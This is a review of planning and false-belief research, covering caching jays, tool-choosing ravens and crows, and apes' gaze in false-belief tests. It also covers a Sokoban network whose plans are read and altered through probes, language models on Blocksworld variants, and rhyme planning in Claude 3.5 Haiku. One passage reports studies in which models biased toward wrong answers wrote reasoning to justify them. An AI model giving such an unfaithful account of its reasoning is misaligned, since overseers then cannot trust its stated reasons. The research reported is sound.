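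Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and compensatory caching predict opposite results. Over nine days, Eurasian jays visited compartments A, B and C in turn, while the food alternated daily between X and Y. Compartment A therefore had X on days one and seven and Y on day four. If both cycles continued, A would have Y on day ten. A jay that predicted this should store X there, while one that evened out past supplies should store Y, which A had offered less often. The jays spread their food evenly across the compartments, which matched neither prediction. A second experiment, which varied whether there was food at all, gave the same result. This is only weak evidence against planning, because planning would have required the jays to track two overlapping cycles.

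In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) show that a single learning model can account for both kinds of jay experiment. When a simulated bird is hungry near a storage site, it becomes more inclined to store food there. This tendency grows if the bird later recovers good food from the site, and shrinks if the food has gone or rotted. The first rule explains the breakfast experiment without assuming that the jays expect breakfast. The model reproduced the results of 28 experiments at least as well as one that planned by replaying past events. But Brea and colleagues fitted its settings to each experiment separately, and no single set of settings captured the differences between experiments. The model's success is evidence that jays could behave this way without planning, but it is not evidence that they actually do so.

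The breakfast result did not replicate in six Canada jays. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few, because even their model often failed to produce significant results with groups as small as those in the real experiments. This is a fair point, but positive results from small groups are also less reliable.

### Ravens, stones and tokens

Critics could attribute the jays' success to special adaptations for storing food. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested ravens on tool use, which is not habitual in ravens, and bartering, which nobody has observed them doing in the wild. They tested five hand-raised adults, four in each task.

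In the tool task, a stone of the right size released food from an apparatus. Each bird had five training trials with the stone and then found that certain other objects did not work. The next day, the bird saw the apparatus with food inside but had no stone. An hour later, in another place, it could choose one object from a tray containing the stone and three useless objects. Experimenters brought the apparatus back 15 minutes later. The bartering task was similar, but the birds had 35 training trials exchanging a token for food and, in the first experiment, could take three tokens per trial.

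The second experiment increased the delay to 17 hours. The third added to the tray a piece of food that the birds liked, though less than the later reward. In the fourth, this food was still on the tray, but the later reward was closer in time and space.

| Experiment | Chose the tool | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
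| 15-minute delay, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Short delay, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Each raven also chose correctly on its first trial in each task, eight first trials in all. Guessing among four objects would produce this result about once in 65,000 attempts. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the choices were not habits and that ravens plan as well as apes do.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected later in 2017 that the stone and the token had already brought the birds food before the test, while the distractors had not. A raven could therefore choose the object it valued most at that moment, without planning. Planning and this preference both predict correct choices from the first trial, so those choices have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, also concludes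 that the study does not demonstrate planning.

The ravens then had to keep the object and use it later, which they usually did, and many hid it in the meantime. Kabadayi and Osvath chose tasks unrelated to food storing, but hiding a valuable object and fetching it later is close to what ravens do with food. The study also does not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the birds wanted food throughout. When the tray held food but no useful object, they took the food every time.

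An experiment with children supports the objection. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, describe how Dickerson, Ainge and Seed showed children a problem and then offered them two high-value objects, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at chance, although they remembered the problem. Children of this age could therefore pass a spoon test without foresight if the useful object were the only valuable one on offer.

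### Lind's simulation

Johan Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested whether learned values could produce the ape and raven results. His model updates two quantities. The first, v(S→B), is the strength of the tendency to respond to stimulus S with behaviour B. The second, w(S), is the value that S has acquired through learning. If the animal does B in response to S and then meets a new stimulus S′, the changes are

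Δv(S→B) = α_v × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of whatever comes next, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and the two α terms are learning rates. The values of both the response and the stimulus move towards the total value of what follows. An object that leads to food therefore gains value, and getting it becomes rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

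Suppose that food is worth 10, both learning rates are 0.2 and everything else starts at zero. These figures are illustrative, not Lind's settings. In its first training trial, a raven picks up the stone. Holding the stone has no value yet, so the tendency to pick it up does not change. The raven then drops the stone into the apparatus and gets food, which raises the value of holding the stone from 0 to 2. In the second trial, picking up the stone leads to something worth 2, so the tendency to pick it up rises to 0.4. Getting food again then raises the value of holding the stone to 3.6.

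The model turns these tendencies into choices with a standard formula. If the three distractors have a tendency of zero, the probability of taking the stone is

P(stone) = e^(βv) / (e^(βv) + 3)

where v is the tendency to take the stone and β determines how strongly the animal favours the best option. With β set to 1, training has the following effect:

| Training trials | Value of holding the object | Tendency to take it | Probability of choosing it |
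|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 82% |
| 35 | 10.0 | 10.0 | over 99.9% |

At the first test, after five trials with the stone, the raven therefore chooses it 82% of the time. As soon as the raven has the stone, its tendency to take it rises again, from 2.6 to 3.4, because holding the stone already has a value of 6.7. This happens before the delay begins, so it makes no difference whether the apparatus returns after 15 minutes or 17 hours. When the raven uses the stone and gets food, the value of holding it rises to 7.4. On the next trial, the probability of choosing the stone is 91%.

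The real ravens chose the stone in 89% of trials in the first experiment and the token in 99%. The calculation also gives a higher figure for the token, because the birds had seven times as much training with it. Lind's own simulations reproduced the main patterns within and between the ape and raven studies. However, a planner would also know more about an object after more practice, so the difference between stones and tokens does not help to decide between planning and associative learning. Like Le Pelley's simulation of monkeys that declined difficult trials, Lind's simulations show that associative learning is sufficient to produce the results, but not that the animals relied on it.

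The fourth raven experiment is harder to explain with the model. When the delay before the reward was shorter, the birds chose the useful object every time, up from about 74%. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that an object with a fixed value should be equally attractive whatever the delay. More practice does not explain the change well either. If the ravens learned fast enough to choose correctly on their first trial, they would have had little left to learn by the fourth experiment. With the settings above, their tendency to take the stone would already be more than 9.8 out of a maximum of 10.

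But the fourth experiment changed more than the delay, because the birds also walked past the apparatus or the bartering experimenter just before choosing, which could have reminded them of the object that went with it. A model in which delayed rewards count for less could also produce the change in the birds' choices. To test whether the birds took the delay into account, researchers could vary it without letting the birds see the apparatus or the experimenter on the way to the tray. Osvath and Kabadayi have continued to defend their interpretation, including in the reply *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018).

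### Crows with three useful tools

Boeckle and colleagues tried to solve the problem of object value by giving New Caledonian crows several valuable tools. The team, which included two critics of the raven study, Taylor and Suddendorf, registered the experiment in advance. The crows learned that a stick got food out of a tube, a stone worked a collapsible platform, and a hook worked a food dispenser. A crow that always took the tool it valued most would choose wrongly whenever the apparatus required a different one.

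The crows next learned the order of events using only the tube. They saw the tube with food inside, chose from a tray five minutes later, and returned to the tube ten minutes after that. When the tube held meat, the best choice was the stick. When the tube held apple, which the crows liked less, and the tray held meat, the best choice was to take the meat straight away.

In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser instead. The tray held all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. The stick had brought the most food in the preceding training but was now useless. Each crow had ten trials, alternating between the two apparatuses. One crow chose correctly nine times, two did so seven times and one three times. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would get seven or more right about 0.1% of the time.

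The crows never chose the apple or the ball in the test, so they may have learned to ignore them. With only three options left, the probability of scoring seven or more by guessing is about 2%, so guessing is still unlikely to explain the scores of three of the four birds. But a crow that had learned only to avoid the stick when the tube was absent, and then guessed between the stone and the hook, would score seven or more about 17% of the time. The scores of seven are therefore weaker evidence that the crows matched each tool to its apparatus than the score of nine, which such a crow would reach only 1% of the time.

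The sample supports the claim that some New Caledonian crows can choose a tool for a specific apparatus they are about to face, but it does not show how common this ability is. Of the nine crows that started training, three failed to learn how the tools worked and two failed to learn the sequence. Three of the remaining four succeeded. Even if those four had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All three successful birds were female, and only one was an adult.

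The crows' choices rule out a fixed preference for the most valuable tool, but not every associative explanation. Training had paired the stone with the platform and the hook with the dispenser. When a crow remembered seeing the platform five minutes earlier, the memory could have made the stone more attractive than the other tools, even if the crow did not expect the platform to return. Lind's rules can explain this if the remembered apparatus counts as part of the stimulus. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation unlikely, partly because of the delays and the new combinations, but acknowledge that they cannot completely rule it out.

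In a related experiment, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) had crows use one tool to obtain another, with each stage of the problem out of sight of the others (*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*). The crows succeeded, but Vonk (2019) raises a similar objection in *Sticks and stones*, where she argues that an associative account casts doubt on how far they represented future states. De Mahy, Esteve and Santariello criticised the three-tool experiment by Boeckle's team in *New test, old problems* (2021), and the team replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

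Boeckle and colleagues propose a control that would help test whether the crows were planning. After showing the crow the platform, the experimenter would remove or destroy it in view of the crow, then offer the same tray of objects. A crow that takes the stone because it remembers the platform should still take it, while one that takes the stone to use later should switch to the apple. The experimenter would first have to confirm that crows will take the apple when no tool is useful, because the birds in the original test never chose it.

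## Planning in artificial agents and language models

A chess program typically plans by using the rules of the game to work through many sequences of moves and choosing the one that turns out best. A neural network that learns only from reward has no such procedure built in. If it plays well, it could have learned to plan or, as with the ravens, it could have learned many habits about which moves suit which positions. But researchers can record and change what happens inside a network, so they can check whether a behavioural sign of planning was reliable.

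### A network that learned Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and an early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on four-box levels. They rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, but gave it no model for predicting the effects of a move and no procedure for comparing sequences of moves.

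The network has a memory shaped like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. It updates each square's numbers using the current picture of the board, the numbers of nearby squares, and a rough summary of the whole board. It has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Its memory carries over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

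Many definitions of planning require an agent to look ahead using a model of the world. Guez and colleagues asked how such a definition should apply to a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. They instead proposed defining planning by three behavioural signs: a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

Their network solved more new levels than any rival, including two with planning machinery built in.

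| Network | New levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' network | 80% | 99% |
| Deep network with no memory (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler network with no memory (CNN) | 25% | 92% |
| Network that simulates future moves (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Network with a built-in planning procedure (VIN) | 12% | 56% |

When the network trained on only 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. To test the third sign, Guez and colleagues made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

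Habits could account for much of this. The network applies the same weights at every square, so if it learns to keep boxes out of corners in one place, it will do so anywhere on any board, with any number of boxes. The two networks with no memory also solved over 90% of new levels.

Fast learning may reflect how well a network's structure suits the task. The network with the built-in planning procedure was one of the slowest to learn Sokoban. But in a simple navigation task, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for Guez and colleagues' network.

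The benefit of extra time is harder to explain by habit, because the board does not change while the network waits. But extra time might help even a network that never considers a sequence of moves, because its memory starts out blank and detailed information spreads mainly from square to square. A habit that depends on distant parts of the board might therefore need several rounds of computation to work properly.

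### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a network of the same design. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. These criteria concern the planning process, unlike those for animals, which concern the circumstances in which an animal acts.

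The researchers first let the network play thousands of levels. For each square at each moment, they recorded the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square and the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, if it ever did. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the 32 numbers, to predict the direction of the push. A second probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

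A probe might succeed by working out the solution itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues therefore kept the probes small and compared them with probes that saw only the board. The probes that read the network's memory did far better. The predicted pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, an early route led to a dead end and the network replaced it with a longer one before the player got there.

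In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance.

### Changing the plan

A network can contain information that it never uses, so a successful probe does not show that the plan guides the network's moves. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory at each square on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. If the network used these patterns to plan, it should solve the level by the long route.

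It did so in 90% to 99% of the levels about the player's route, depending on the layer they changed, and in 56% to 81% of the levels about the box's route. Random patterns of similar size worked between 4% and 34% of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to redirect single pushes in ordinary difficult levels and succeeded 49% of the time. The network seemed to resist changes that would have trapped a box. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. This adds little, because three independent attempts with a 49% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time. But even 49% is good evidence that the network uses what the probe reads, since the changes often made it push a box in a specific direction it would not otherwise have chosen.

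### What the network does with extra time

Bush and colleagues also used the probes while holding the network still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The plan they read from its memory became a better prediction of its later moves. They also tested copies of the network saved at different points in training, and those with clearer plans gained more from extra time. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together during training.

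Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first few steps of a level. Although each step slightly reduces the reward, they suspected that circling gave the network time to finish its plan. When it began to circle, its plan was worse than at the same point in other levels, with an F1 score of 51% versus 68%. F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed pushes against false alarms. The plan then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 when the network was not circling.

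If the network circles to gain time, standing still should work just as well. Six idle steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network went on to follow the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The remaining circles may have been accidents. In levels that the network could solve only with six idle steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them.

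### How the network builds a route

An agent can form a plan without searching, that is, without generating several plans, estimating where each leads and picking the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found little evidence that the network searched. They could not find separate values for competing plans, and the time the network needed for a level was only weakly related to how much work a standard search program did on it.

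Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced the computation through the network's weights. Of the 96 numbers that the three layers hold for each square, 59 represent future movements. A high value for "right", for example, means a box on that square will move right. When the experimenters erased the values these 59 carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by about 58%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by about 10%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by about 41%.

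The network extends short pieces of route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it so that another route can take over. When two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

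So the network considers alternatives and rejects some because of where they lead, which meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. But its evaluation is crude, because a route's strength does not depend on its length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually chooses short routes because they join up first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

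### How good the behavioural signs were

Guez and colleagues were right that their network plans, and it benefited from extra time for the reason they proposed. The other two signs were less informative. The deep network with no memory learned Sokoban much more slowly, yet Taufeeque and colleagues could read its future pushes almost as accurately as those of the network with memory (F1 scores of 84.5% and 86.4%). Because the network without memory works out its plan afresh before every move, it cannot benefit from waiting, and a researcher who relied on the benefit of extra time as a sign of planning would have concluded that it did not plan.

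Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on simple but long zigzag corridors. It solved them up to a size of 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much extra time it had, whereas a systematic search would eventually find the way through. The later study made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. Its routes had probably been fading over long distances, a limit one would not expect in a conventional planning program.

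All of this research concerns small networks, mostly playing one game. Their memory has the same layout as the board, which makes a plan unusually easy to find. Language models are far larger and have no such layout, so most research on whether they plan still relies on observing their behaviour.

### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. It includes a classic puzzle called Blocksworld, in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. It can hold only one block at a time and cannot take a block that has another on top. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames the actions and the relations between blocks. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and "block A is on top of block B" becomes "block A craves block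 B".

This surface alteration removes familiar wording but leaves the logic of the problem intact. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) explains that the aim is to test whether models use common-sense knowledge to produce plans. Models are trained on much text in which people pick things up and put them down, so they can often guess a sensible next action from the words alone. A conventional planning program uses only the stated rules, so it should do equally well on both versions.

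Early language models did much worse on the Mystery version of Blocksworld than on the original. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the original problems. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), models of this kind solved only a few percent of the Mystery version. The first paper took this gap as evidence of "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models were adapting text they had seen before.

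In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones, but its gains did not extend well to longer or unsolvable problems.

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, compared several models on 300 problems with four blocks.

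| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 96% | 35% |

GPT-4.1 performs nearly as well as a planning program on ordinary Blocksworld, but much worse when the actions are renamed, for example when "attack" means "pick up". Its performance therefore depends heavily on the words used. This does not show that it cannot plan, because the new names also bring misleading associations, and a person who had to use them might make more mistakes too.

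Kharlapenko and colleagues' results suggest that this interference matters. QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of names. It did worst when the names suggested reversible actions, such as "open" and "close", or together suggested some other activity, such as gardening. It did better with names that did not fit together. If the only problem were losing the help of familiar words, QwQ should have done about equally badly with all the unfamiliar names.

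One set of names consisted of random strings. QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings back into the usual actions, and finished in about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that QwQ's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. A surface alteration can therefore lose its value as a test once researchers publish it.

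Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked at how QwQ represented the renamed actions. As its reasoning went on, the activations for words that played the same role in different versions became more alike, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers took these activations from late in successful solutions and added them early in new attempts, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. So the model works out what an action does regardless of its name, and this helps it solve the problem. But QwQ's base model, which lacks the training in reasoning, formed similar representations when it read the same text. The advantage of reasoning models may be that they write enough text to form these representations. The experiment does not show how QwQ chooses between sequences of actions once it has represented what each action does.

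### Near-perfect scores

More recent models have largely closed the gap. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld and a renamed delivery puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without additional planning software. Its scores on the four sets had a standard deviation of 1%, so it must have solved at least about 95% of the Mystery problems. GPT-5 mini was less consistent, averaging 76.6% with a standard deviation of 23.2%, and GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the paper's planning method.

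A score like Gemini's shows that the model does not need the familiar words, unless it has learned to translate the new ones back. It does not show that the model compares possible futures, because a model could learn to solve every ordinary Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, without ever considering an alternative. With n blocks, this method takes at most 4(n − 1) actions, because the model may have to take n − 1 blocks down and put n − 1 back up, with two actions each time. For five blocks, the maximum is 16 actions, which is also the length of the longest plans required in the original PlanBench problems.

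The recipe leaves a signature because it often wastes actions. Suppose that A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have A on the table with B still on C. The shortest plan has two actions, picking up A and putting it on the table. The recipe also takes B off C and puts it back, which brings the total to six. If researchers asked for the shortest plan, a model that used the recipe would fail on problems like this one, while a model that compared plans should find the two-action solution.

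A model that solves harder and more varied problems is also less likely to be following a single recipe. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), OpenAI's o3 controlled a simulated Blocksworld with up to 20 blocks and succeeded in 38 of 50 scenarios. Its lowest score was 6 out of 10, when it could see only part of the scene, but ten attempts are too few for a reliable comparison.

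Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, provide better evidence. They created 360 new tasks based on the latest International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and used software to check every solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional program. GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional programs, while GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, solved none. The language models did worse when all meaningful names were removed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best programs.

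Because the tasks are new, the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions, and their success without meaningful names rules out common-sense guessing as the main explanation. They must be using a fairly general method to find action sequences that work. The remaining drop in performance suggests that meaningful names still help them, as they would help most people. This drop is a poor reason to deny that the models plan, because a planner can also use wording to decide which actions to try first.

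A reasoning model may do much of its planning in its written reasoning, where it can try a sequence, notice a problem and start again. But researchers cannot treat this text as a complete record of how the model reached its answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. Such a model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasons, so some preparation can happen without appearing in the text.

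### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model writing a rhyming couplet might improvise until the end of the second line and only then look for a rhyme, or it might choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, to find out which method Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used.

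In Lindsey and colleagues' main example, the first line ended in "grab it" and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

If Haiku had been improvising, suppressing "rabbit" at the start of the line should have had little effect on the last word, because Haiku would not yet have chosen it. The experiment with "green" also counts against the idea that an active feature simply makes its word more likely everywhere. If it did, "green" could have appeared at any point, but Haiku put it at the end and wrote the earlier words to fit.

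The evidence from Haiku is narrower than the evidence from Sokoban. Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's computation using a replacement model, which the blog post *how a llm thinks* describes as a more interpretable version of Haiku. The two models may not work exactly alike. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) also point out that such explanations of language models are valid only for the prompts examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input. *What's the plan?* measured rhyme planning in several other language models and reported circuits similar to Haiku's, so the result is probably not unique to Haiku.

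Haiku seems to meet two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, since it represents a future word and this word influences the words it writes before it. Whether Haiku evaluates its options is less clear. "Rabbit" and "habit" may both have become active simply because they rhyme with "grab it", and Haiku may then have used whichever was more active. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could see a route disappear because it led to an obstacle. A comparable test for rhymes would make one of the candidate words unusable later in the poem. For example, a rule could require the third line to begin with the last word of the second and then continue in a way that only one candidate allows. If Haiku evaluates its options, the feature for the unusable word should fade before Haiku starts the second line.

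## False-belief tests in apes and language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others and to use them to predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability.

Psychologists usually test children with a short story. In the version that *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* gives, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will think the marble is, and the correct answer is the basket.

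The test requires Sally to have a false belief about where the marble is. If she had watched Anne move it, a child could answer correctly by giving its actual location, without considering what Sally knows. Because she did not see the move, the correct answer is "basket", where she still believes the marble is, and a child who goes by its actual location will wrongly say "box". Children usually pass from about the age of four.

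*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two requirements that Quesque and Rossetti set for a theory-of-mind test. The mental state being attributed must differ from the subject's own, and no simpler process should be able to produce the right answer. A false-belief test meets the first requirement, but researchers still disagree about whether a simpler process could pass it.

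### The logical problem

An ape cannot see a belief. If it attributes one to a person, it must infer the belief from something observable, such as which way the person was facing when an object went into a box. But it could also go straight from the observation to the prediction:

- He was facing the box, so he believes the object is in there, so he will look there.
- He was facing the box, so he will look there.

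Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk have pressed this objection. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls it the logical problem and has tried to overcome it. It is a form of the many-to-one problem that is hard to solve, because someone can write a rule based on whatever observable difference the experimenters introduce. Halina (2015) explains in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* that Derek Penn and Povinelli showed how to construct such a rule for every positive result. They concluded that non-human animals reason only about what they can observe.

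Halina replies that an explanation needs to do more than fit the results. Suppose a runner's weight is the same before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. This reading fits the claim that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, but it is not evidence for the claim, because the scale would have shown the same thing if the claim were false. Experiments on mindreading could have contradicted the mindreading hypothesis, whereas an account that gains a new rule after each experiment can be made to fit any result.

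This reply works well against someone who keeps adding rules, but less well against a single rule stated in advance. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants may simply expect people to search for things where they last saw them. This rule predicts success on the standard false-belief test as strongly as belief attribution does, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations, given success, is about 1.

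### Where apes look

Apes had failed earlier false-belief tests, in which they had to act on their prediction, for example by choosing food. Human infants had apparently passed easier tests, in which researchers only recorded where the infants looked. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) adapted one of these looking tests for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans.

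The apes watched videos of a man in conflict with King Kong, a person in an ape-like costume, while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. In one experiment King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Two introductory videos showed the man searching in the correct place. In the stone experiment's test video, the man saw the stone go into a box and later left. King Kong then took the stone away altogether. When the man came back, he reached towards the middle, which did not indicate which box he would choose, and the researchers recorded which box the ape looked at first.

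With the stone gone, an ape could not succeed by looking at the stone's real location, and an ape that merely expected an ignorant man to make a mistake had no reason to prefer either box.

In one version of the video, King Kong moved the stone from one box to the other while the man was watching. In the other version, he moved it after the man had left. The table shows which strategies would lead an ape to the box where the man should believe the stone is.

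| What the ape goes by | Stone moved while the man watches | Stone moved while he is away |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stone was first | Wrong box | Right box |
| Where the stone was last | Right box | Wrong box |
| Where the man last saw the stone | Right box | Right box |
| Where the man believes the stone is | Right box | Right box |
| Actual first looks at the right box | 8 of 10 | 9 of 12 |

In the haystack experiment, 30 of 40 apes looked at either haystack, and 20 of them looked first at the correct one. Guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. In the box experiment, 22 of 30 apes looked at either box, and 17 of them looked first at the correct one, which would happen by guessing less than 2% of the time. Twenty-nine apes took part in both experiments, and their combined results were clearly better than chance.

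The results rule out the strategies based only on the stone's first or last position. They do not distinguish between the last two strategies in the table. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a single rule cannot easily explain all the other evidence that apes understand what others see and want.

### The green shirt

Heyes (2017), in *Apes Submentalise*, proposed an explanation that does not even require a rule about people. The man wore a bright green shirt. When the green reappeared, it could have reminded the apes of where the stone was when they last saw green, so they looked there. This explanation also predicts the correct box in both versions. Heyes uses the term submentalising for general processes of attention, learning and memory that produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. She suggested repeating the experiment with coloured shapes in place of the actors.

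Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, did this with 43 apes, replacing the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. The apes followed the movements closely, but only 22 looked at either box at the critical moment. Of these, 14 looked first at the box that had held the stone when the semicircle left, which was not significantly more than expected by chance. The apes did not look longer at that box either. The paper concludes that cueing by colour and position is not enough to explain the original result.

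The first looks are rather weak support for this conclusion. The apes looked first at the predicted box 64% of the time with the shapes and 77% with the actors. If there were no real difference between the two videos, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. Even if the shapes had been as effective as the actors, an experiment with 22 first looks would have missed statistical significance nearly 40% of the time. Fewer apes looked at either box with the shapes, which may mean that the shapes did not remind them of the stone, or just that the shapes interested them less than the actors did.

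Even a perfect result would not have solved the logical problem, because an ape that expects people to search where they last saw something has no reason to apply this rule to a semicircle.

### A barrier that some apes could see through

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tried to remove the cue that such a rule depends on. They adapted an idea that Heyes proposed in 1998, in which the subject learns from its own experience whether it can see through an object and then has to predict what another individual behind the same object will do.

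The experimenters gave 23 apes experience of an opaque cloth barrier and 24 apes experience of one they could see through from close up. From a distance the two barriers looked identical. All the apes then watched the same video, in which the man saw King Kong hide an object in one of two boxes and then went behind a barrier that looked the same. King Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque should expect the man to search the original box. Apes that had learned they could see through it should expect him to know that the object was gone, so they should have no preference between the boxes.

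The researchers measured how long each ape looked at each box during the man's six-second reach:

bias = (time on original box − time on other box) / (time on both boxes)

An ape that looked at the original box for 2 seconds and the other for 0.5 would have a bias of 0.6. Among apes that looked at either box, the 13 in the opaque group had a significant bias towards the original box, while the 17 in the see-through group did not. The difference between the groups was also significant (P = 0.033).

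The first looks did not differ between the groups. Kano and colleagues point out that looking time has given more consistent results than first looks in several studies, which is a reasonable argument for relying on it. But correcting for the two measures would raise the P value for looking time to 0.066, just above the usual threshold. They also switched from black to white barriers during the study, after a black one frightened a chimpanzee, and analysed only the trials with white ones. The result is encouraging but needs to be replicated.

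If it holds up, the design answers one form of the logical problem. Both groups of apes saw the same man do the same things, so a rule based only on what the video showed cannot explain why their looking differed. Neither group paid more attention to the object's movements than the other.

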